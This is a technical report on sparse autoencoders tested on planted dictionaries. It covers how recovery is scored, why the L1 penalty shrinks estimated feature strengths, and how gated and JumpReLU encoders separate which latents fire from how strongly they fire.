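# L1 shrinkage and alternative sparse autoencoder activations tested on planted dictionaries

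## Planted dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and how recovery is scored

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each vector in a dataset as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. It is mainly used to interpret language models, which turn text into long vectors of numbers. A widespread hypothesis holds that each of these vectors is a sum of directions for concepts such as "noun" or "North America", each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. The concepts far outnumber the vector's dimensions, so their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this arrangement superposition. A sparse autoencoder can sometimes recover the individual directions from the sum.

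Early sparse autoencoders typically kept the sums short with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the total strength of the directions in use. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate those strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Newer designs (gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU encoders) are meant to keep the sums short without shrinkage. Researchers can't directly test on a language model whether these designs find truer directions or only estimate the strengths better, because nobody knows the model's true features. As Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, they rely instead on proxy scores, such as how well a few learned directions predict the topic of a text.

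In a planted dictionary test, the experimenter picks a set of directions, builds artificial vectors from them, and trains an autoencoder on the vectors alone. The experimenter then checks the result against the original directions and the record of which ones each vector used. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an early test of this kind from Conjecture, planted twice as many directions as dimensions. A plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered them with penalties spanning almost a factor of ten.

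When a method recovers a planted dictionary, the result holds only for the generator that produced the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that applying such a result to a trained network requires knowing how that network's features behave. Failure is easier to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), whose benchmark *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 planted features, argue that a method is unlikely to work on a real model if it fails on data built exactly to its assumptions.

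### The generator

A planted dictionary consists of N directions d₁, …, d_N, each a vector of length one in D dimensions, with N larger than D in the cases of interest. A direction together with its firings is a feature. To make one sample, the experimenter flips a biased coin for every feature, so that feature i fires with probability pᵢ (a Bernoulli variable). A feature that fires receives a random nonnegative strength cᵢ; for a feature that stays silent, cᵢ = 0. The data vector is the weighted sum

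x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N.

The features active on one sample form its support. The average support size, p₁ + … + p_N, is the L0 of the data. Richer generators make some features common and others rare, let features fire together, or allow a feature to fire only when its "parent" feature does.

Planted tests differ greatly in difficulty. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The easiest setting of Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, has 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, with 60 active. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 1/√D, but among thousands of directions, each one's nearest neighbour is much closer. The absolute cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36 in the first test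 and 0.13 in the second. This cosine scales roughly as √(ln N / D) for N directions, so it depends much more on the dimension than on the number of directions.

The strengths given to the planted features also affect the score. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) draw them from a Gaussian centred on zero, so half are negative. An autoencoder whose hidden units can only output zero or more cannot represent a feature whose strength can be positive or negative with a single unit, so it scores low on such a test for a reason unrelated to penalties.

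### The autoencoder and its loss

The hidden units of the autoencoder are its latents. Latent j has an encoder row eⱼ, a bias bⱼ and a decoder column wⱼ, and the computation takes three steps:

- the encoder gives the latent a linear score, its pre-activation: aⱼ = eⱼ·x + bⱼ
- an activation function σ turns the score into the latent's output: fⱼ = σ(aⱼ)
- the decoder adds up the columns: x̂ = f₁w₁ + … + f_M w_M

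Most implementations also include a decoder bias, which absorbs any constant offset in the data. In the plain version, σ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The newer designs mainly change σ.

Training minimises the average over samples of

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_M).

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, their sum is the L1 norm of the latent vector. Choi and colleagues include the factor of one half, as do Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, while Korznikov and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues omit it. The rest of this report includes the factor, so a λ from a work without it has to be divided by two before comparison.

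The convention also requires every decoder column to have length one. Without this constraint, training could repeatedly double a column and halve its latent's output, which would halve that latent's contribution to the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that when there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents produce exactly the same vector. Accurate reconstruction therefore can't single out the combination that generated the data, and sparsity is the extra criterion for choosing among them. The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents with an output above zero. Because L0 is a count, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the L1 penalty serves as a smooth substitute that pushes small outputs all the way to zero.

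### Interference

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest useful example, which has three features in two dimensions, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any two of them have a dot product of −½. Suppose each encoder row equals one feature direction and there is no bias. When feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, the three pre-activations are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the code is exactly right even though three features share two dimensions. The −½ terms are interference, which is the part of a feature's pre-activation that comes from other active features not orthogonal to it.

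Interference causes errors once two features are active. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the pre-activation of latent 1 is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is slightly too low. The pre-activation of latent 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so latent 2 does not fire even though its feature is active. If all three features are equally active, they sum to the zero vector, and no decoder could distinguish that sample from one with no active features.

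A positive dot product between two feature directions causes the opposite error, a false positive. Suppose the directions are 60° apart, so their dot product is ½. When feature 1 fires alone at strength 1, latent 2 gets a pre-activation of ½ and fires although its feature is absent. A bias of −½ would prevent this, but when feature 2 fires alone, the same bias would silence latent 2 if the feature's strength is below ½ and reduce its activation by ½ otherwise.

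In high dimensions, many small overlaps between features add up. With k active features of similar strength in D dimensions, the interference on an unrelated latent is typically about √(k/D) times that strength. For 20 active features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.45 times the strength of one feature. If an encoder used the true feature directions as its rows and fired whenever the score passed half a typical strength, it would fire wrongly for roughly one absent feature in eight, or about 400 false positives on a sample with 20 genuine firings. Training has to find different rows and biases to avoid these errors.

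### What the scores measure

The usual score for directions is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Song and colleagues define it as the average absolute cosine between learned decoder columns and true directions, after the Hungarian algorithm pairs them one to one to make the total absolute cosine as large as possible. In the older literature on separating mixed signals, MCC compares outputs instead. For example, *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) correlates each latent's values with those of its matched factor. Choi and colleagues and Barin-Pacela and colleagues still use "MCC" in that sense, and O'Neill and colleagues use it for both outputs and directions. From here on, MCC refers to directions only.

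MCC does not measure when a latent fires. One control in Chanin's audit shows this by shuffling the decoder columns among the latents of a trained autoencoder. The MCC stays the same because the set of columns is unchanged, but each latent now responds to one feature and writes another into the reconstruction. Because MCC is an average, it also hides how errors are distributed, and when there are fewer latents than features, it excludes the unmatched features.

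In low dimensions, a dictionary can also get a respectable MCC by chance. The small test by Song and colleagues has 16 directions in 8 dimensions. A random direction in that space has an absolute cosine of about 0.68 with the nearest of the 16, and a whole dictionary of random columns would average roughly 0.6 after matching. The 0.63 they measured for a standard ReLU autoencoder, against 0.97 for TopK, is therefore barely better than chance.

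Other researchers, such as Korznikov and colleagues, count a feature as recovered when some decoder column has a cosine above 0.8 with it. The count is easy to read, but it treats a cosine of 0.79 as a failure and 0.81 as a success, and without one-to-one pairing a single latent can count as recovering two similar features. The pairing rule may matter little in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on a language model and found very similar trends with one-to-one pairing and nearest-neighbour matching, with nearest-neighbour scores only slightly higher.

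Firings are scored separately, by treating each latent as a detector for its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is high only if both are. Accuracy would be useless here because each feature in the test of Korznikov and colleagues fires on only 0.625% of samples, so a latent that never fires would be right more than 99% of the time. Because features are so rare, even a low false-positive rate greatly reduces precision. A latent that catches every firing of such a feature, but also fires on 0.625% of the samples without it, has a precision of about half. All three scores treat a firing of strength 0.01 the same as one of strength 10.

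Strength error compares a latent's activation fⱼ with the feature's true strength cᵢ. The simplest version averages the ratio fⱼ/cᵢ over the samples where both fire, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. A correlation between true and estimated strengths cannot replace this ratio, because halving every output leaves the correlation unchanged.

Explained variance is the only score here that doesn't need a planted dictionary, so papers on language models report it most readily. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the data. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

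The three features at 120° are enough to pull all these scores apart. Let every sample contain exactly one active feature at strength 1, each feature equally often, and consider five autoencoders that a ReLU encoder can implement exactly:

| Autoencoder | Outputs when feature 1 fires | Explained variance | MCC | Precision | Recall | Strength ratio | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
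| Halved | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leaky | 1.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Turned by 20° | 1.14, 0, 0.39 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.14 | 2 |
| Reversed | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 2 |

The halved autoencoder has the right directions and the right firings but the worst reconstruction of the five. In the leaky one, all three latents fire on every sample. The three directions sum to zero, so an extra 0.1 on each latent cancels out and the reconstruction stays perfect. Turning the decoder by 20° lowers MCC only slightly, and all three features still pass a threshold of 0.8 or even 0.9, but each latent now fires for two different features. The reversed autoencoder's columns point opposite to the true directions, which doesn't lower its MCC because MCC uses the absolute value of the cosine. This autoencoder rebuilds feature 1 as the sum of the other two latents.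 Its reconstruction and MCC are both perfect, but none of its firings are correct. One-to-one matching on signed cosine would have given it a score of 0.5.

Larger tests also show that explained variance alone is not evidence of recovery. The BatchTopK autoencoder of Korznikov and colleagues explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a decoder column at a cosine above 0.8. A ReLU autoencoder in the experiments of Choi and colleagues explained 66% of the variance, with a mean matched cosine of 0.983. These tests differ in their dimensions, overlaps and number of active features, so they don't establish which activation is better.

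### Why comparisons need a matched L0

In the table, the three faulty autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly use two or three latents per sample, while the data have one active feature per sample. Fixing L0 at 1 rules out all three. The sparsity level therefore partly determines which wrong solutions an autoencoder can reach, so comparing two activations at different sparsity levels mixes the effect of the activation with the effect of the level.

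That second effect can be large even without interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average and one positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder learned all five directions at an L0 of 2 but not at an L0 of 1.8, even though training at 1.8 started from the true solution. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of that feature's direction. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component.

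A larger version, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, shows why this happens. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary held to the same L0. When too few latents are allowed per sample, a column that blends features that tend to occur together recovers some of what the missing latents would have contributed. Researchers often rank designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, which here would put the true dictionary below a wrong one. Setting L0 too high also produced blends, though many latents stayed correct.

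Firing scores also shift with L0. On their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so an activation function could score high on precision or on recall merely because of the L0 chosen for it.

TopK and BatchTopK encoders take the target L0 as a setting. For L1-trained and JumpReLU encoders, the experimenter controls only λ, whose relation to L0 is nonlinear and changes with the data. The benchmark therefore uses an automatic controller, which compares a running average of L0 with the target after each training batch and raises or lowers λ by at most 0.03%. The controller equalises only the number of active latents, so an L1-trained autoencoder with mostly faint activations can have the same L0 as a TopK autoencoder with strong ones.

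On planted data, the natural target is the L0 of the data themselves, which is unknown for a language model. Shi and colleagues report that in Chanin's audit, the scores for directions and for firings peak at different values of L0, so comparing designs at a single L0, even the data's own, can favour whichever design does best there. Training and comparing every design at several L0 values gives stronger evidence.

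## The case against the L1 penalty: it shrinks what it selects

### The early planted tests

The early Conjecture test made a plain L1 penalty look sufficient. It used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as features. About five features fired on each sample, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and some fired far more often than others. The experimenters also wanted certain features to fire together, but their procedure correlated only the features' frequencies. Once those were fixed, each feature fired independently, so the data were easier than intended.

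They trained many autoencoders with different L1 coefficients and dictionary sizes, and scored each one by averaging every true direction's highest cosine with any decoder column. Unlike MCC, this score doesn't require one-to-one pairing, so extra copies of a feature don't lower it. With 512 latents, coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 gave good recovery. Weaker penalties allowed accurate reconstructions from wrong directions, and stronger ones left too few latents active. With a coefficient of 0.1, dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all the directions, although the score fell slowly as the dictionaries grew.

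Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger coefficients. At least part of this came from the loss function, which averaged the penalty over the latents, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each unit of activation. The loss function also averaged the squared error over the 256 dimensions. If it is rewritten as half the summed squared error plus a summed penalty with coefficient λ, a coefficient of α with 512 latents becomes λ = α/4, and the successful range of λ was about 0.0075 to 0.075. As the next derivation shows, a feature firing alone loses exactly λ, so a feature of average strength (0.5) would have lost between 1.5% and 15% of its strength. The score compared only directions, so it could not detect this loss.

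The method did not transfer cleanly to a language model. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge acknowledge substantial differences between the planted and language-model results. On the language model, dictionaries of different sizes never matched each other with an average cosine similarity above about 0.4. In a later retrospective, one of the experimenters attributed the poor results to too little training, and listed as a separate unsolved problem that the L1 penalty should make an autoencoder systematically underestimate the true feature strengths.

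### One active feature

Suppose one feature fires with strength g, one decoder column equals its direction, and only that latent responds, with output f. The loss is

½(g − f)² + λf.

Its slope in f is f − g + λ, which is zero at

f = g − λ.

If g is below λ, the slope is positive for every f above zero, so the best output is zero. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9, a feature of strength 0.2 comes out at 0.1, and a feature of strength 0.05 comes out at zero. Every feature stronger than λ loses the same 0.1, which is a larger share of a weak feature than of a strong one.

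Setting f slightly below g lowers the total loss because the squared error is almost flat near f = g, while the penalty falls at a constant rate as f decreases. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives an example in which a feature of strength 1 is estimated as ½. The example uses a penalty coefficient of 1 and omits the factor of one half in the error, which is equivalent to λ = ½ here. The paper distinguishes two jobs of the encoder's output, showing which features are active and estimating how strong they are. The penalty is needed for the first job because nothing else keeps the code sparse, but it only biases the second.

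Losing weak features can add up even when each one is unimportant. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised case in which the decoder columns are orthogonal and already correct. Part of the data lies along one stable direction, and the rest varies randomly across many others. They prove that if the penalty and the total size of the spread-out part stay fixed, the squared length recovered from that part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

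At λ = 0.1, a component of strength 1 along a single direction keeps 81% of its squared length. In their model, a component with the same average squared length keeps about 15% if it is spread over 100 directions and about 0.04% if it is spread over 900. So even with a perfect dictionary, the penalty still shrinks a diffuse signal. But Ma and colleagues prove an analogous result for TopK encoders, which have no L1 penalty, so part of this loss comes from sparsity itself.

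### Shrinkage on a language model

In early 2024, an experiment on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, tested the one-feature account. Its loss averages the squared error over D dimensions and adds c times the total activation. For one feature, the optimum is g − cD/2. Multiplying this loss by D/2 gives the form above with λ = cD/2, so the two formulas agree. The experiment used c = 0.002 and the model's vectors had 512 dimensions, so λ was 0.512, or 256 times c, if the training code averaged the error in this way.

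They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on the output of each of the model's six layers. Because the true strengths were unknown, they measured suppression by dividing the length of each reconstruction by the length of its input. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and almost 1 in the last.

This ratio overstates shrinkage because, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, an imperfect autoencoder's reconstructions are shorter than its inputs on average even when it has no bias in scale. For data centred on zero, an unbiased autoencoder that explains 75% of the variance would have a ratio of about 0.87. They propose a better measure, the relative reconstruction bias γ, which is the average squared length of the reconstruction divided by its average dot product with the input. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest squared error any single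 rescaling can achieve, so γ = 1 means no overall shrinkage. On a one-layer language model, they found that γ was below 1 for L1-trained autoencoders and fell further as the penalty increased. This confirms the bias on a language model, but γ doesn't identify which features lost strength because it is computed from the whole reconstruction.

The Pythia experimenters then tried to repair their trained autoencoders. They froze the encoder so that the same latents would fire, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and trained without the penalty. Adjusting the scales and the decoder bias reduced the squared error by 6%. It also closed about 16% of the gap in perplexity between the original language model and the model running on the reconstructions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Retraining the decoder columns as well raised these figures to about 9% and 24%. When they let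 the encoder train too, far more latents fired, so the code lost much of its sparsity.

The repair also tested the formula. If every feature loses the same amount, weak features should need larger multiplicative corrections than strong ones, and the absolute correction should not depend on strength. Both predictions roughly held. The multiplicative correction had a correlation of −0.71 with log strength, compared with only −0.08 for the absolute correction.

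The formula also implies that a feature's frequency should make no difference, but frequent features received larger corrections, with correlations of 0.79 for the scale and 0.57 for the absolute change. False positives are one plausible reason. When a feature is rare, interference causes a larger share of its latent's firings, and a larger scale would make those wrong firings worse. Training without the penalty would then raise the scale less for rare features than for frequent ones, even if the penalty had shrunk both by the same amount.

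### Two active features

The one-feature formula also leaves out the features that fire alongside. Suppose two features fire together, their directions have cosine ρ, and the decoder columns are correct. Let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the two outputs fall short. The squared length of the reconstruction error is e₁² + e₂² + 2ρe₁e₂. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero for each output gives

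e₁ + ρe₂ = λ and e₂ + ρe₁ = λ.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that e₁ and e₂ are equal whenever the directions differ, so each feature loses

λ/(1 + ρ),

provided that both are strong enough to survive. The table gives the results at λ = 0.1 for a feature of strength 1 that fires together with a feature of strength 0.4.

| Cosine ρ | Loss per feature | Output for strength 1 | Output for strength 0.4 |
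|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.933 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| −0.5 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| −0.7 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

When the two directions point partly the same way, their shortfalls add up in the reconstruction, so the squared error limits them more tightly. When the directions partly oppose each other, the shortfalls partly cancel, so reducing both outputs lowers the penalty and adds less squared error.

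The other active feature can also affect whether a weak feature appears at all. At λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.15 would come out at 0.05 on its own. If a feature of strength 1 fires with it at ρ = −0.5, the weak feature comes out at zero and the strong one at 0.825. The opposite can happen at a positive cosine. A feature of strength 0.08 comes out at zero on its own, but at 0.013 when a strong feature fires with it at ρ = 0.5.

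If k features fire together and every pair has cosine ρ, the loss per feature is λ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With five features and λ = 0.1, this is 0.071 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.167 at ρ = −0.1. Random planted directions have cosines of both signs, so the losses vary from sample to sample. The loss typically varies by about 12% of λ with five active features in 256 dimensions, as in the Conjecture data, and by 40% or more with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, as in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

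No fixed rescaling of the latents can undo these losses. Even isolated features lose a constant amount, so a scale that restores a strength of 1 leaves a strength of 0.2 too low. Adding λ back would correct isolated firings but leave an error whenever an overlapping feature was also active. A refit avoids both problems because it keeps each sample's set of active latents and re-estimates their strengths without the penalty. If that set and the directions are correct, the active directions are linearly independent, and the data contain no noise, the refit gives the exact strengths, but it cannot restore a feature that the penalty has removed.

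These results describe the best possible code for each sample, which a trained encoder only approximates. Each latent has a single bias, so it must subtract the same amount whether its feature fires alone or with others. Suppose the encoder rows separate two features perfectly, their cosine is −0.5, and samples with just one of them are as common as samples with both. If both latents have the same bias, the best one subtracts 1.5λ from every firing, a compromise between λ for a feature firing alone and 2λ for both firing together. Adding 1.5λ back would fully restore the strengths in this special case. When there are more features than dimensions, a linear score cannot separate every feature from all the others, so some of the error would still vary with the other active features.

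### The bias of a ReLU

The link between the penalty and the bias is direct. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive common encoders from a single step of the proximal gradient method, an iterative way of finding a sparse code. For nonnegative outputs and an L1 penalty, a step of size one that starts with all outputs at zero gives

fⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·x − λ).

This is a ReLU encoder whose rows equal the decoder columns and whose biases all equal −λ. Further steps would correct for overlaps between the columns, but a ReLU encoder has only one step, so training has to adjust its rows and biases instead.

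A ReLU encoder can underestimate strengths even without an L1 penalty. A latent's score before the bias is g + n, where g is the feature's strength and n is the interference from other active features. When the feature is absent, the score is n. A bias of −τ then keeps the latent inactive as long as n is below τ, but it also reduces the output to g + n − τ whenever the latent correctly fires. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this trade-off with a latent whose score is usually low, but not always negative, when its feature is absent.

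The required bias can be large. With five active features of similar strength in 256 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.14 times the strength of one feature. If the encoder rows equalled the true directions, limiting false positives to one in a thousand absent features would require a bias of about −0.43 times that strength. A typical firing would lose 43% of its strength, and the 512 latents would still produce about one false positive every two samples. In the harder setting, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the same limit would require a bias of about −1.4 times the typical strength, which would suppress most true firings. Trained rows can reduce the interference, so these figures don't predict what a trained encoder will do.

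Lengthening an encoder row can correct the shrinkage at only one firing strength. If τ is 0.5, doubling both the row and the bias keeps the same cutoff and, without interference, turns a strength of g into 2g − 1. A strength of 1 then comes out correctly, but 0.75 becomes 0.5 and 1.5 becomes 2, so the encoder exaggerates the differences between weak and strong firings. Longer rows fully solve the problem for a feature that always fires at the same strength, so a planted test with constant strengths would hide this fault.

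Longer decoder columns would not remove the penalty's shrinkage either. The plain L1 penalty needs columns of length one, since training could otherwise evade it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies each output by the length of its column:

λ(f₁‖w₁‖ + … + f_M‖w_M‖).

Lengthening the column and reducing the output to match no longer changes this penalty, so the columns can have any length. The penalty still causes shrinkage, however. If s = f‖w‖ is the latent's contribution to the reconstruction, the loss for one feature is ½(g − s)² + λs, which is again smallest at s = g − λ.

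Researchers identified the problem with negative biases long before they applied sparse autoencoders to language models. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) observed that hidden units in several kinds of regularised autoencoder tended to develop large negative biases. Two of their examples, trained on small image patches, had no L1 penalty. One had a penalty on how sensitive its hidden units were to changes in the input, and the other learned to reconstruct images from corrupted copies. They traced the biases to the fact that hidden units both select which directions take part in the reconstruction and set their coefficients. They argued that a unit should respond only in a small region, but that its output there should be proportional to its score, with nothing subtracted.

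They also trained an autoencoder with sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and replaced these with bias-free ReLUs at test time. A linear classifier then recognised images much more accurately from the hidden units' outputs. The swap changed the shape of the activation function as well as the bias, so the improvement can't be attributed to the bias alone. Classification accuracy also doesn't show whether the estimated strengths were right. The algebra is stronger evidence for the fault, because it applies to any ReLU that needs a negative bias to reject interference.

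### The same bias in regression

Statisticians had long known about L1 shrinkage from regression. Finding the best code for one sample with a fixed decoder is a regression problem in which the data vector is the response, the decoder columns are the predictors, and the latent outputs are the coefficients. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, which fits a regression while limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With orthogonal predictors of length one, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets those that would cross zero to zero. For positive coefficients, this is the rule g − λ again.

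Tibshirani also worked out the case of two correlated predictors with positive coefficients, where both coefficients shrink by the same amount whatever the correlation. This is consistent with λ/(1 + ρ) because Tibshirani fixed the sum of the coefficients instead of λ. If the true coefficients are 6 and 3 and the limit on their sum is 8, each must shrink by 0.5. The correlation determines which λ would produce that limit. Training an autoencoder fixes λ for all samples, so the shrinkage depends on the overlaps.

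Tibshirani's analysis of prostate cancer data gives a concrete example of selection and shrinkage. The lasso kept three of eight predictors, and a search for the best subset chose the same three. The second method estimates its chosen coefficients by ordinary least squares, which amounts to a refit:

| Predictor | Best subset | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Log cancer volume | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Log prostate weight | 0.25 | 0.10 |
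| Seminal vesicle invasion | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The coefficients fell by 0.09, 0.15 and 0.12. Prostate weight, which had the smallest coefficient, lost 60% of it.

Tibshirani wanted this shrinkage because least-squares estimates from noisy data often vary widely from one dataset to another, and accepting some bias can make predictions more accurate overall. There is much less to gain on planted data without added noise. Once the support and directions are right, there is no noise to smooth out, and shrinkage can only make the strengths less accurate.

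In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (2001), Fan and Li wrote that a good penalty should leave large coefficients nearly unbiased, set small ones to zero, and avoid sudden jumps in the estimate when the data change slightly. A penalty leaves large coefficients nearly unbiased if it stops rising once they are large. The L1 penalty keeps rising at the rate λ however large the coefficient is, so it shrinks a strength of 100 by the same amount as a strength of 1.

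Among penalties proportional to a power of the coefficient's size, Fan and Li showed that only L1 both sets small coefficients to zero and avoids jumps, but it shrinks the remaining coefficients by a constant amount. Hard thresholding, which keeps a coefficient unchanged above a cutoff and sets it to zero below, removes this shrinkage but introduces a jump. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders have a jump of this kind. Fan and Li proposed a third option, a penalty that starts out like L1 and gradually levels off. With λ = 0.1 and their recommended setting, a lone coefficient of 0.15 would shrink to 0.05, as it does under L1, while anything above 0.37 would stay unchanged.

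## The case for separating selection from strength: gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders

An L1 penalty grows with the strength of each activation, but the argument for gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders is that sparsity only requires limiting how many latents fire. These encoders first select which latents fire, then estimate their strengths without a penalty. A refit does something similar after training, but by then the decoder has already learned from shrunken strengths. Separating selection from estimation during training lets the decoder learn from unshrunk strengths throughout. The algebra of a single latent cannot show whether the decoder then learns better directions.

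### Gated encoders

The gated encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers for each latent from the same input, after subtracting the decoder bias from that input:

- a gate score, πⱼ = eⱼ·x + βⱼ, which determines whether the latent fires
- a magnitude, mⱼ = ρⱼ(eⱼ·x) + bⱼ, which determines how strongly it fires

The latent outputs mⱼ if both numbers are positive, and zero otherwise. Both paths use the same encoder row eⱼ, but each has its own bias, and the magnitude path also has a positive scale ρⱼ. Separate rows for each path would increase the autoencoder's parameter count by about 50%, while sharing them adds only two numbers per latent to a plain ReLU autoencoder. In an experiment on a one-layer language model, sharing the rows also gave slightly better reconstructions at a given sparsity.

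Training the gate is harder. The obvious loss would charge λ for every open gate, but a gate is a step function, which is flat on both sides of its jump, so this charge has a gradient of zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore penalise the positive part of the gate score. With a factor of one half on each squared error, their loss is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(π₁) + … + ReLU(π_M)) + ½‖x − x̂_gate‖².

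The first term is the error of the real reconstruction, which uses the magnitudes. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate scores. Alone, this penalty would close every gate, because the real reconstruction error can't pass a gradient through the step function to push a gate open. The third term, the auxiliary loss, prevents this by penalizing the error of a second reconstruction, x̂_gate, built directly from the positive parts of the gate scores. To keep that error low, a gate score has to be high when its latent is needed. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error trains the encoder but not the decoder columns.

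For a single feature of strength g with the correct decoder column, the last two terms are the L1 problem again:

½(g − π)² + λπ.

The best gate score is therefore g − λ, which the encoder can produce with a gate bias of −λ. The magnitude path has no penalty, so its best output is g. With λ = 0.1, features of strength 1, 0.2 and 0.05 now give latent values of 1, 0.2 and 0. The penalty still shrinks the gate score, but that score no longer sets the latent's strength.

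The L1 penalty still controls selection, however. Where it would remove a weak feature because an overlapping strong one is active, an ideal gate trained on the same L1 problem would also stay closed, and the magnitude path can't restore a feature whose gate is closed. The penalty also affects the shared encoder rows, because its gradient passes through the gate scores, and only the decoder columns are free of its direct influence.

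Unshrunk outputs can also be wrong because the magnitude path applies one fixed linear rule to each latent, whereas a refit solves for all the active strengths together. If interference adds n to g, the latent's output is g + n. Gating removes the systematic subtraction but not the interference. Measurements on language models are consistent with this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their relative reconstruction bias γ was close to 1 for gated autoencoders on the one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, which rules out overall shrinkage but not errors in individual strengths.

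Unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary loss made the sparsity–reconstruction trade-off worse on the one-layer model, as expected if the decoder columns should not learn from shrunken strengths. But in their later JumpReLU work, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a gated variant with an unfrozen decoder and a penalty weighted by column length, and its trade-off was similar to the original's. Freezing may therefore matter only with the original penalty. The auxiliary loss seems necessary. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) removed it from a gated design that allows negative outputs, and 98% of the latents died on language-model data.

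### From a gate to a threshold

Because the two paths share a row, a single threshold can replace the gate. The gate is open when eⱼ·x is greater than −βⱼ. Multiplying both sides by ρⱼ and adding bⱼ turns this into a condition on the magnitude:

mⱼ > θⱼ, where θⱼ = bⱼ − ρⱼβⱼ.

The latent outputs its magnitude unchanged when that magnitude is above θⱼ, and zero when it is below. This activation function is called JumpReLU because the output jumps from zero to θⱼ at the threshold. If θⱼ is zero or negative, the gate never blocks a positive magnitude, so the latent acts as a plain ReLU. In the one-feature example, ρ = 1, b = 0 and β = −0.1, so the threshold is 0.1.

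Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy case to show why the jump helps. A feature is on half the time. When it is off, interference from other features gives the latent a normally distributed score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is on, the score has mean 2 and standard deviation ½. A ReLU encoder has an adjustable cutoff t and scale m, and outputs m(score − t) above the cutoff. The cutoff therefore sets both whether the latent fires and the point from which its strength is measured. A gated encoder can use a different value for each.

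The table shows the consequences. We define the correct output as the score itself when the feature is on and zero when it is off.

| Encoder | Fires when off | Silent when on | Average output when on | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cutoff 0 | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| ReLU, cutoff 1 | 16% | 2% | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| ReLU, cutoff 1, output doubled | 16% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 16% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.21 |

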